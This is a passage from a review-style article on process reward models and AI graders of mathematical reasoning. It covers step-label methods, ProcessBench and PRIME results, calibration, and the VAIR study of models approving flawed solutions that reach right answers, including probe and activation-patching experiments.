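| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
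| A language model that judges each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three PRMs differ little in how often they picked a right answer, and none did as well as a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. They differ much more on ProcessBench. The first two PRMs were trained on the same solutions with different labels, so the labels must explain the gap between them. The human labels cover other solutions, which may account for part of the third PRM's advantage. But those solutions are all to MATH problems, and the third PRM still did best on both sets of olympiad-level problems.

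On Omni-MATH, one of those two sets, the Monte Carlo PRM found the first error in only 12% of flawed solutions and approved only 54% of correct ones. We would expect both failures from its labels, which reward wrong steps that a model can later correct and penalise valid steps that are hard to continue from. On grade-school problems, where models seldom fail after a valid step, the same PRM scored highest of the three.

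Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed before a step counted as correct. The PRM did worse on both tests as the requirement became stricter. Many steps with low success rates are apparently correct but difficult.

#### Why counting right answers favours lenient PRMs

Suppose a model writes two solutions when asked to simplify 16/64. One strikes out the sixes and answers 1/4, which is correct. The other divides the top and bottom by 16 but gives 1/5 as its answer. Best-of-N evaluation scores only the final answer, so a PRM that penalises striking out the sixes may pick the second solution and be marked wrong, while a PRM that misses the error will probably pick the first and be marked right. Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N scores therefore overstate how well lenient PRMs check reasoning.

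This is visible in ProcessBench, where c and v differ in 521 solutions (15%) that have a right answer and at least one wrong step. About half of these (259) are from Omni-MATH, and only 7 are from grade-school problems. Zhang and colleagues trained two PRMs from the same base model, one on Math-Shepherd, a public set of Monte Carlo labels, and the other on PRM800K. Their percentages imply that the Math-Shepherd PRM was nearly useless for finding errors in the 521 solutions, since it found only 19 wrong steps, while the PRM800K one found 174.

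They also found that four publicly available PRMs each gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the answer, and the lowest score has the most influence on both the product and the minimum of the step scores, so the choice of solution depended largely on how these PRMs scored the answer. One of the four was trained on Monte Carlo labels, and two derived their step scores from a model trained on labels for whole solutions.

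An estimate of eventual success is naturally low at the end of a wrong solution. A model that makes a mistake halfway through can still recover, but once it has given a wrong answer, its chance of success is zero. An estimate of whether each step is correct should instead drop at the mistake.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet the resulting PRM did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. They used the same filter for the two PRMs they released, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The smaller model found the faulty step in 290 of the 521 solutions, and the larger in 342.

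#### Scores on ProcessBench

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a newer checker, their own company's model FxAI-DM. The model has about 26 billion parameters and was not trained on step labels. It reads a question with a fixed list of options and gives a probability for each option without writing any text.

| Checker | Average F1 | F1 on Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
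| 7-billion-parameter PRM with Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels | 28.9 | 7.7 |
| 7-billion-parameter PRM with people's labels | 56.5 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge the solutions | 61.9 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with filtered labels | 73.5 | 66.3 |
| FxAI-DM | 77.2 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, with filtered labels | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| o1-mini, asked to judge the solutions | 87.9 | 82.4 |

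The score for FxAI-DM is an average over random halves of the benchmark, and Agnihotri and Kapoor first used 100 labelled solutions to set its cutoff, so the score isn't exactly comparable with the others. The other scores all date from January 2025. The best checker at that time was a general model that reasons before giving a verdict, and much stronger reasoning models have come out since, so scores above 87.9 are probably possible.

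Better use of Monte Carlo labels also helps a good deal. Xie and colleagues trained a PRM on their corrected labels, then repeatedly replaced any label that differed strongly from the PRM's score. Its average F1 was 57.4, about as good as the PRM trained on human labels, compared with 30.4 for a PRM trained on the uncorrected labels.

### Wrong steps that look right

Human labels of step correctness can be skewed towards correct steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that 73.1% of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. A long solution can contain many correct steps and a single wrong one. Standard training treats each step separately, so a PRM can do well by approving most steps that look plausible.

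On PRMBench, another test of step judgements, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected only 4.3% of correct steps but approved 69.3% of wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues argue that approving bad reasoning does more harm than rejecting good reasoning. Suppose a checker approves every good solution and a share α of the bad ones, and the user picks an approved solution at random. If p is the share of solutions that are good, then with enough samples the chance of picking a good one approaches

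p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this is 0.75, and further sampling will not raise it. A checker that rejects some good solutions but approves no bad ones only makes the user wait longer for a good one.

The formula is the same as the one for updating v after a right answer when t = 1, with α in place of g. If "good" means sound, a checker that approves exactly the solutions with right answers has α = g. A PRM adds something to an answer check only if it rejects some of the flawed solutions that get the answer right.

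Agrawal and colleagues' training method, PRISM, compares steps in pairs. The PRM sees the same partial solution with a correct next step and a wrong one, and training minimises

−log σ(r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the correct and the wrong step, and σ is the function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is large when the wrong step scores higher. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. Agrawal and colleagues created more by treating later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps, which brought the total to about 220,000 without new human labels.

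PRISM cut the share of wrong steps that the PRM approved from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps that the PRM rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. The share of approved steps that were correct rose only from 89.4% to 91.9%, because most steps in the test were correct.

The extra pairs also change what the score means. If a step gives the roots of a quadratic before simplifying it, the roots may be correct and may even follow from the earlier steps, but PRISM treats the step as wrong because it comes too early. This could help a PRM catch jumps in reasoning, a common flaw in solutions that reach the right answer, but it also penalises some valid inferences. Because the loss depends only on the difference between two scores, it trains a PRM to recognise the better step but doesn't make the score a probability.

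### Are the scores good probabilities?

A ranking is enough to choose among solutions, but deciding whether to trust a particular one requires a probability. Most work on calibrating PRMs targets the probability of eventual success.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) interpret a process reward model's score as the chance that a given model will reach the right answer from the steps so far. They estimated the true chance by having the model finish each partial solution many times. On AIME problems, the expected calibration error of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B ranged from 0.24 to 0.51 across six models, mostly because its scores overestimated the chance of success.

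Some of this error may come from comparing the scores with the model's chance of solving the problem rather than with the correctness of the steps so far. The PRM was trained only on labels that a judge of step correctness agreed with. If a weak model gets the first three steps of an AIME problem right, a score near 1 is accurate for those steps but a poor estimate of the model's chance of solving the problem. The PRM also has no information about which model will continue the solution.

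Park and colleagues fine-tuned the PRM for each model on the measured success rates. This reduced the ECE on AIME to below 0.1 in every case. The lowest ECE, 0.004, is for a Llama model that solves only 0.4% of these problems, so always predicting failure would do almost as well.

Their PRM gives several estimates of the success rate, including a cautious one that the true rate should exceed about 90% of the time. They use it to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

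N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For C = 0.99, this gives 7 attempts when p is 0.5 and 44 when p is 0.1. A PRM that reported 0.5 when the truth was 0.1 would stop after 7 attempts, with only a 52% chance of success. For this purpose, the chance of eventual success is exactly the right quantity, and the correctness of the steps so far would be a poor substitute.

#### How reliable is the estimate?

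A success rate of 12 out of 16 is only an estimate, and another 16 continuations might give 9 or 14. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a PRM called BetaPRM to predict a range of plausible success rates. For each step, it gives a Beta distribution, a standard curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, with a mean μ and a concentration κ. The mean serves as the step's score. The concentration measures how reliable the score is, and the standard deviation of the distribution is

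√(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

A step with μ = 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.18 when κ = 4 and 0.04 when κ = 99. Training rewards BetaPRM for assigning high probability to the number of successes observed among 16 continuations, so it heavily penalizes a narrow distribution centered far from the observed success rate.

A high κ does not imply a high v, because BetaPRM could assign high confidence to an estimate that a step leads to a right answer half the time, whether or not the step is valid.

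Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on problems with images. Compared with a standard PRM, it raised the accuracy of best-of-16 selection by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the base model. It detected wrong steps about as well as the standard PRM. Both had an F1 of 61.9 with one base model, and their scores differed by about a point or less in either direction with the other three. The comparison isn't quite even, since selection used both μ and κ, while error detection used only the score. Still, this pattern fits the labels, which record eventual success.

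Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two sources of error in such scores. One is the PRM's own error about the model that wrote the continuations for its training labels. The other is the difference between that model and the one now solving the problem:

score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two models' chances of success from the same step. Suppose q₁ is 0.90, q₂ is 0.50, and the PRM gives a score of 0.85. The score is 0.35 too high for the second model. This is the sum of the PRM's error on the first model, −0.05, and the 0.40 difference between the two models' chances of success.

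BayesianPRM combines several scores for each step. It gives more weight to those that best explain the observed successes, then shifts some weight towards the lower scores to counter overestimation. Across four sets of problems with images, its average ECE was 0.186, compared with 0.257 for a standard PRM and 0.286 for BetaPRM. So predicting a range didn't improve the calibration of BetaPRM's mean here. BayesianPRM's shift towards lower scores assumes that the new model is weaker than the old one, and could worsen calibration if the new model were stronger.

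A written step is equally valid whichever model continues from it, so the term q₁ − q₂ would not appear if the score measured soundness.

#### Calibrating the correctness of steps

The probabilities from FxAI-DM are closer to what v requires. Agnihotri and Kapoor gave it the solution up to each step, asked whether the step was correct, and compared its answers with the human labels for 16,548 steps in ProcessBench. To calibrate the probabilities, they used a formula with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

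calibrated probability = σ(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

where p is the model's original probability. The number b moves all the probabilities up or down, and a makes them more or less extreme.

| Step probabilities | AUROC | ECE before calibration | ECE with 100 labels | Brier score with 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FxAI-DM | 0.972 | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| A general language model of the same size | 0.940 | 0.211 | 0.015 | 0.058 |
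| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.954 | not given | 0.012 | 0.051 |

Calibration leaves the AUROC unchanged but brings all three models to nearly the same ECE, so the low ECE of 0.011 does little to distinguish one model from the others. The AUROC and the Brier score are better evidence that FxAI-DM separates correct steps from wrong ones.

These results don't yet provide a trustworthy v. The steps come from solutions with both right and wrong answers, and the figures don't separate the 521 discordant cases. Small errors in the step scores also compound over a long solution. If each step in a 20-step solution is correct with probability 0.98 but the model reports 0.99, the product of its scores is 0.82, while the true probability that the whole solution is correct is 0.67.

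Calibration may not carry over to new problems either. FxAI-DM can also estimate the probability that a final answer is right, and Agnihotri and Kapoor use this estimate as a reward in training. They calibrated the estimates on problems of mixed difficulty. On a set of hard problems, the estimates averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. On programming tasks, only 74% of the answers it originally rated above 0.9 were right.

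### Do PRMs beat ORMs?

Lightman and colleagues' comparison favoured PRMs, but it used only mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated it in mathematics and in 14 domains including law, health and history, using questions with ten options. They trained a discriminative version of each kind of reward model, which gives only a score, and a generative version, which first writes out its own check of the solution.

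In mathematics, the discriminative PRM again beat the discriminative ORM, though the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM. Across the 14 domains, the generative ORM did best, the two discriminative models were about equal, and the generative PRM was not competitive.

Lee and colleagues give several reasons. People labeled the mathematics data, but a language model labeled the other domains. The discriminative PRM got much worse when Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K. Long solutions are another problem, because a PRM that takes the lowest step score will reject a whole solution if it wrongly rejects a single step. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, it will reject 40% of perfect solutions with 10 steps and 79% of those with 30. In the multi-domain tests, the PRMs got worse relative to the ORMs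 as solutions got longer.

The generative PRM was also at a disadvantage because it learned mostly from short solutions. Lee and colleagues trained it only on checks whose verdicts matched the labels for every step up to the first error, and checks of long solutions rarely passed this filter.

All of these comparisons count a reward model as correct when it correctly predicts whether the final answer is right. This matters most for solutions with a wrong step and a right answer, which Lee and colleagues call "aha" cases because a model may have noticed its mistake and recovered. They find that PRMs do particularly badly on these cases, and that larger PRMs do worse than smaller ones while larger ORMs do better.

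The "aha" cases in ProcessBench are the same 15% of solutions that Zhang and colleagues used to test whether PRMs can find hidden errors. A PRM succeeds in their test by catching the wrong step, but fails in Lee and colleagues' test if that step leads it to reject the solution. The larger PRMs may have done worse in Lee and colleagues' test partly because they were better at noticing errors.

ORMs take the reasoning into account. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps of these solutions with steps from other solutions, the ORMs' performance fell sharply, especially for the larger ones. An ORM can use the reasoning as evidence about the answer, as a good estimate of c should. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an ORM with 72 billion parameters reached an average F1 of 38.9 on ProcessBench when it scored solutions one step at a time, beating several PRMs, including the original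 one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, which scored 31.5.

Neither test of the 521 solutions distinguishes solutions where the model corrected its mistake from those where the mistake happened not to affect the answer. A PRM should arguably accept the first kind and reject the second. Testing whether PRMs do this would require labels that record whether the final answer still depends on the wrong step.

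## Can models spot bad reasoning when the answer is right?

A model can often judge a solution correctly without following its reasoning. It can solve the problem itself and approve the solution if the answers match. Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning reveal this shortcut, because a model that relies on it will approve them.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) presents VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), a dataset of 1,001 such solutions. Psychologists have found that people are usually better at evaluating reasoning than at producing it. Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether this also holds for reasoning models, whose training mostly rewards right answers.

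### Planting the flaws

The problems come from MATH, GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems) and ProcessBench's versions of both. Sun and colleagues took a sound solution to each problem, damaged either the solution or the question in one of four ways, and left the final answer unchanged. They checked the results by hand.

| Flaw | How they made it | Example | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Delete a fact from the question | The question no longer gives the size of a class, but the solution still starts from 24 students. | 258 |
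| Missing step | Delete an essential step | A 60-mile ride has one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. "60 − 20 = 40, so the stops are 25 miles apart." | 228 |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in a random order | The solution subtracts 20 from 24 before working out where the 20 comes from. | 259 |
| Circular argument | Have Gemini 3 Flash write an empty argument | In 3x − 5 = 7, x must be 4 "to maintain algebraic harmony". | 256 |

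Sun and colleagues also use two control sets of 861 solutions each. One contains sound solutions with right answers. For the other, they asked Gemini 3 Flash for plausible mistakes that lead to a wrong answer.

Graders marked each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant flawless. Their instructions were to judge only the reasoning, and included six marked examples. Among these, a shuffled solution got 1, and a solution to a question with a missing premise got 0. A grader counted as correct if it gave 3 to a sound solution and less than 3 to a flawed one, even if it took marks off for the wrong reason.

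### How models and people did

Nine reasoning models each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. Each gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of those with wrong answers. Of the VAIR solutions, however, o1 graded only 25.2% correctly, GPT-5 51.6%, DeepSeek R1 53.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 fell between DeepSeek R1 and Gemini. The models rarely gave a score of 2, so they mostly either treated a flaw as serious or gave full marks.

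Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 American adults, who each solved three problems and graded nine solutions to other problems. They solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 83.1% of the sound solutions, 80.3% of the wrong-answer solutions and 74.5% of the VAIR solutions. The gap between solving problems and grading VAIR solutions was 6.3 points for people and about 70 points for o1. People also did better on VAIR solutions than most of the models. However, the comparison favours people because they saw only grade-school problems, while the models also faced the harder MATH problems and did worse on them.

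People spent less time grading a solution than solving a problem. The models, however, wrote more when grading VAIR solutions than when solving the problems, so lack of effort doesn't explain their grading failures.

To see what full marks from each grader are worth, we can use the odds rule from earlier. When every answer is right, full marks multiply the odds that the reasoning is sound by the share of sound solutions that get them, divided by the share of flawed ones that do:

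| Grader | Sound solutions given full marks | Flawed solutions given full marks | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | at least 90.5% | 74.8% | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | at least 90.5% | 48.4% | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| People | 83.1% | 25.5% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | at least 90.5% | 21.1% | 4.3 to 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | at least 90.5% | 16.6% | 5.5 to 6.0 |

Someone with a v of 0.6 should raise it to about 0.75 after full marks from GPT-5, and to about 0.9 after full marks from Claude Fable 5. These figures assume a mix of flaws like VAIR's. A different mix could change them a great deal, because the nine models caught most circular arguments, but many struggled with shuffled steps and all did poorly on missing steps.

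#### Process reward models

Models trained to judge solutions did no better. Sun and colleagues tested three PRMs and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each of the four marks. The models' accuracy on VAIR ranged from 41.6% to 67.8%. They caught 74% to 91% of the circular arguments but only 18% to 49% of the missing steps.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had the best score on VAIR. It rejected a solution if any step scored below 0.5, but it also rejected about a fifth of the sound solutions. For the flawed solutions it accepted, the lowest step score averaged above 0.8, similar to the average for sound solutions, so a somewhat stricter cutoff would not have helped much.

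Sun and colleagues suggest two explanations. A PRM may give too little weight to whether a step follows from earlier ones, so it approves steps that look fine on their own. Monte Carlo labels may also train it to approve steps that a strong model can recover from. The second explanation is weaker for this PRM because its developers filtered those labels.

### Are the planted flaws really bad reasoning?

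People caught about half of the missing steps but rejected only 17% of the sound solutions, so they did notice missing steps to some extent. Sun and colleagues describe the first result as close to chance, but random guessing would also have rejected half of the sound solutions. People often either overlooked the missing steps or didn't mind them.

The models may have been right to accept the missing step. In the cycling example, the solution leaves out 40 − 15 = 25, but the question gives the 15 miles, so the answer of 25 follows from the information given. By the definitions used here, the step is a valid inference, though a large one. DeepSeek R1 gave the solution full marks and wrote that the calculation must have used the rider's 15 miles. Sun and colleagues count this as inventing an excuse, but most teachers would probably make the same assumption. A gap in a harder problem can be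 more serious, since the missing step may be the one the problem is meant to test.

Omissions are hard to notice outside mathematics too. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read a model's reasoning about moral questions and detected omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts. Their agreement and trust also depended more on whether they accepted the verdict than on whether they found an error in the reasoning. People therefore also show the bias that Sun and colleagues look for in models.

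Full marks are even easier to defend for shuffled solutions. One VAIR problem asks how long Jake watched a 52-hour show on Friday. The shuffled solution starts with 22 + 11 = 33 and 52 − 33 = 19, and only afterwards explains that the 22 hours are from Monday to Wednesday and the 11 from Thursday. Every statement is true and every number is explained, so a reader could reorder the lines into a sound argument. GPT-5.4 called the order "not ideal" but found no real logical flaw. Giving full marks still broke the marking instructions, which included a shuffled solution with a mark of 1, but it doesn't clearly show that the model failed to recognise invalid reasoning.

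A missing premise is a more serious fault, because the solution relies on a fact the question doesn't give. But these cases don't quite fit the name VAIR, because without that fact the question has no right answer. A grader can't confirm the original answer by solving the problem unless it guesses the missing fact or remembers the original problem, which it could do with well-known sets like GSM8K and MATH.

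Even some of the circular arguments, which seem the clearest failures, are debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and other invented laws, then declares that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, and Sun and colleagues object that the model credited the student with an equation, t + 2t = 60, that the student never wrote. But the solution does correctly state that 20 is the only number that makes 60 when added to its double, which is the same equation in words. It just doesn't show how someone could find that number.

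Solutions with missing or shuffled steps make up 487 of the 1,001. Every model except o1 made fewer than 487 mistakes, so their overall scores could mostly reflect leniency toward these two flaws. But leniency can't explain everything. In a separate test, open models were told to reject invented premises, yet three still accepted between 27% and 37% of the solutions with a missing premise.

### What the graders wrote

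Sun and colleagues think the models have an answer confirmation bias, in which a right answer makes a grader more likely to accept the reasoning. They looked for signs of it in what the models wrote while grading. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified each text by whether the grader had solved the problem independently or traced the solution step by step, and by whether it had missed the flaw, noticed something odd and explained it away, or rejected the solution because of the flaw.

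On VAIR solutions, graders often solved the problem themselves and then either missed the flaw or excused it. When the answer was wrong, they still often solved the problem first, but they almost never excused a flaw.

This fits the proposed bias, but the sorting is rough. When people labelled 100 of the texts, they agreed with Claude Haiku 5.5 on the grader's method in 73 cases, compared with about 51 expected by chance. Of the 47 texts that Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled as independent solving, people thought 18 traced the steps. The two methods can be hard to tell apart. For example, GPT-5.4 recalculated every number in the solution about Jake's show and matched each one with the student's, which both solves the problem and checks the steps. For several closed models, Sun and colleagues had only the developer's summary of the chain of thought.

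### Looking for validity inside the model

A model grading a solution might detect flawed reasoning and still approve it. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained linear probes on open models' activations to predict whether a solution's reasoning was valid. In these experiments, the models judged solutions correct or incorrect instead of giving them marks.

Sun and colleagues first trained the probe only on cases that the model had judged correctly, meaning sound solutions it approved and flawed ones it rejected. On new cases of the same kind, the best probe for GPT-oss-20B was about 89% accurate. On flawed solutions that the model had approved, its accuracy fell below 50%. They conclude that the model represents validity in some cases, but that a correct answer can corrupt the representation.

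A simpler explanation is that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict, which would work equally well in training because the verdict always matched the truth there. The probe would then call the solutions that fooled the model valid, because the model was about to approve them, and its accuracy on them would fall below chance. Sun and colleagues retrained the probe on random labels and found that it no longer worked, so the original result is unlikely to have come from overfitting. But this test can't show whether the probe learned validity or the verdict, because the original labels fit both equally well.

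The probe could also have learned to recognise particular kinds of flaw. GPT-oss-20B caught 94% of circular arguments and 68% of missing premises, but only 41% of missing steps and 23% of shuffled solutions. If those rates hold across the whole dataset, about 73% of the flawed solutions used to train the probe had circular arguments or missing premises, while about 77% of those the model failed to catch had missing or shuffled steps. A probe that had learned to detect pompous language would do well on the flawed solutions used in training and badly on those the model failed to catch.

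Sun and colleagues also followed the probe's estimate as the model wrote its evaluation. When the model judged a solution correctly, the estimated probability of validity stayed near 1 or near 0 throughout. For flawed solutions that the model accepted, the estimate started around 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. The right answer may have gradually outweighed a correct impression of the reasoning. We would also expect this pattern if the probe tracked the model's verdict and the model was undecided at first.

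#### Training the probe on every case

Including the fooled cases in training should help, because the verdict then no longer matches the truth. Sun and colleagues report that even this probe did little better than chance on solutions that fooled GPT-oss-20B, and conclude that a linear probe can't separate these from valid reasoning. Their breakdown by flaw suggests otherwise:

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B: verdict / probe | Qwen3-4B: verdict / probe | Qwen3-235B: verdict / probe |
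|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7% / 97.3% | 88.3% / 95.8% | 100% / 98.1% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% / 66.4% | 63.0% / 68.0% | 73.2% / 78.0% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% / 84.0% | 17.2% / 84.1% | 50.0% / 92.5% |
| Missing step | 41.1% / 56.9% | 13.7% / 65.5% | 37.5% / 70.0% |

GPT-oss-20B rejected 22.8% of the shuffled solutions, and the probe identified 84.0% as invalid. If both figures describe the same solutions, the probe must have flagged at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the model accepted. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 27% for missing steps and possibly none for missing premises. Across all four kinds of invalid solution, the minimum is 47%. The overall result can therefore look like chance even though the probe detects shuffling well.

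So the model's activations contain information about shuffled steps that its verdict doesn't reflect. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the model detects the flaw but accepts the reasoning anyway. The model may instead have detected the odd order and reasonably treated it as unimportant. The prompt for this experiment told graders to reject gaps, invalid steps and invented premises, but didn't mention the order of the steps.

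Recognising a shuffled text also doesn't require detecting whether its reasoning is valid. A probe could learn separate patterns for disorder and pompous language. Training it on three kinds of flaw and testing it on the fourth would show whether it had learned something the flaws have in common.

### Swapping in a wrong answer

The comparison between VAIR and the wrong-answer controls has a weakness, because the two sets contain different kinds of mistake. A model might do better on the controls simply because a wrong formula is easier to spot than a missing step. Sun and colleagues' last experiment avoids this by changing only the answer:

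1. Take a flawed solution that fooled the model and has a whole number as its answer.
2. Make a copy in which the answer is one higher, run the model on it, and save the activations at the answer.
3. Run the model on the original solution, but replace its activations at the answer with the saved ones.
4. See whether the verdict changes from correct to incorrect.

Replacing the activations in every layer flipped 80.5% of the verdicts for Qwen3-0.6B, 52.2% for Qwen3-4B and 55.6% for GPT-oss-20B. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, the rate was between 40% and 46%, depending on the flaw. Replacing the activations in every layer is close to editing the answer in the text, so Sun and colleagues also tried replacing them only in the layer where the probe worked best. This flipped 47.2%, 27.6% and 14.2% of verdicts for the three smaller models, in the same order.

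The right answer is therefore part of the reason these models approve flawed solutions. But a solution with a wrong answer deserves rejection however good its reasoning is. An unbiased grader that accepts shuffled steps would also flip its verdicts if it required both a right answer and acceptable reasoning. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a student simplifies an algebraic expression with a string of empty principles. After the swap, GPT-oss-20B rejects the solution because the planted answer is 22a⁵ instead of 21a⁵, but it still doesn't mention the empty principles.

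Swapping wrong answers into sound solutions would be a useful comparison. If those verdicts flipped just as often, the experiment would show only that the models check answers. Removing the answer would test the bias more directly, since a grader that had been relying on it would have to judge the reasoning.

After the swap, the original probe's estimate of validity fell as the model wrote its evaluation, even though the student's reasoning was the same up to the final answer. If the probe measured only the soundness of that reasoning, its estimate should hardly have changed. The probe therefore seems to track the model's overall judgement of the solution, which combines the reasoning with the answer.

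Sun and colleagues attribute the bias to training that rewards right answers, but they didn't test this by training models in different ways.

### Mistakes that models make themselves

Planted flaws may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. PRIME, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues that includes the 16/64 example, uses model-written solutions to university-level problems in science, mathematics and engineering. Eighteen people with backgrounds in these subjects judged whether each answer was right and whether sound reasoning led to it.

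Wang and colleagues found that 16.98% of all the solutions in their benchmark, including those with wrong answers, were lucky guesses, or false positives. The paper's percentages imply 429 lucky guesses among 2,527 solutions. This doesn't show how often models guess luckily in general, because Wang and colleagues chose solutions that were hard to check. They had GPT-OSS-120B judge each candidate eight times and kept only those on which its verdicts disagreed.

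A checker scores a point on PRIME if it correctly decides whether the whole solution, including its reasoning, is acceptable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 88.6%. Checkers usually did better when they reasoned before giving a verdict, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 77.0% to 86.0%.

Lucky guesses were much harder. The next table shows five checkers' results, along with the average test scores of two Qwen3 models after Wang and colleagues used each checker to reward them in training:

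| Checker | Final answers judged correctly | Whole solutions judged correctly | Lucky guesses caught | Score after training, 8B / 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% | 34.2 / 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4% | 75.2% | 22.1% | 34.4 / 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8% | 77.3% | 29.4% | 37.2 / 42.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.0% | 79.7% | 36.8% | 41.3 / 44.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0% | 81.6% | 45.9% | 41.7 / 47.1 |

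CompassVerifier is a tool for comparing final answers, so it missed nearly all the lucky guesses. On the other solutions, CompassVerifier was right about 87% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B about 89%, so most of the difference between their overall scores comes from the lucky guesses. GPT-OSS-120B's 45.9% may be unusually low for a model of its ability, because the selection removed every solution on which it was consistently right.

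PRIME is more lenient than VAIR about omissions. Checkers are told to presume the reasoning is correct unless they find an error or inconsistency, and to treat a missing step as an imperfection. They still missed most of the lucky guesses there, so VAIR's strictness about missing and shuffled steps can't fully explain the low scores on VAIR.

#### Better checkers and better training

In the table, checkers that judged whole solutions more accurately also produced better models. Across the five checkers, accuracy on whole solutions accounts for 94% of the variation in the 8B model's scores and 92% in the 14B model's, while accuracy on final answers accounts for only 55% and 44%. CompassVerifier judged final answers better than either Qwen3 checker, but training with it produced the worst models. Five checkers are too few to rule out other explanations. For example, GPT-OSS-120B may have produced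 better models for reasons unrelated to lucky guesses.

Wang and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B to reward either any right answer or only right answers with acceptable reasoning. The stricter reward raised the 14B model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.9% to 37.1%, and its average over seven tests from 43.2% to 47.1%. But the model's score fell from 41.3% to 31.6% on one of the seven, a broad set of graduate-level questions called SuperGPQA. All seven tests are scored only on final answers, so they don't directly show whether the model's reasoning improved.

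### Knowing what is wrong

VAIR and PRIME would both give a checker credit for rejecting a flawed solution, even if it did so for the wrong reason. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave 24 models 300 short proofs in propositional logic, written in a simple formal language that the prompt explained. Half of the proofs were incorrect. The models had to decide whether each proof was correct and, if it wasn't, identify the first error and classify it as a syntax, type or logic error. A program checked their answers.

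This removes the ambiguity about what counts as a flaw. Matching an answer also doesn't help much, because the question includes the conclusion the proof is supposed to reach.

| Model | Correct verdict | Correct verdict and error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 86% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |

GPT-4o's verdicts were no better than chance, and it misidentified the error in most of the bad proofs it rejected. DeepSeek-V3 rejected nearly every bad proof, but it rejected 291 of the 300 proofs overall, so this doesn't show that it could recognise bad ones. When weaker models wrongly rejected a proof, they sometimes began describing an error and then concluded that it wasn't one.

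The gap is much smaller for the best models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that this is partly because models with nearly perfect scores have little room to improve when the task gets easier. But o3 misidentified more of the errors than GPT-5 despite having the same accuracy on verdicts, so that isn't the whole explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 never misidentified the error in a proof they had correctly rejected.

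Strong models can therefore follow a short proof line by line and find where it breaks, at least when the prompt spells out the rules. This makes an inability to check individual steps a less likely explanation for their failures on VAIR. With informal solutions, models have to judge how much a student may skip, and they are usually lenient. Even the strongest models still struggled with proofs of several hundred lines.

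Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found the opposite of the gap in VAIR. Models often wrote proofs containing a faulty inference that they rejected when given it on its own.

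## Do models represent validity separately from truth?

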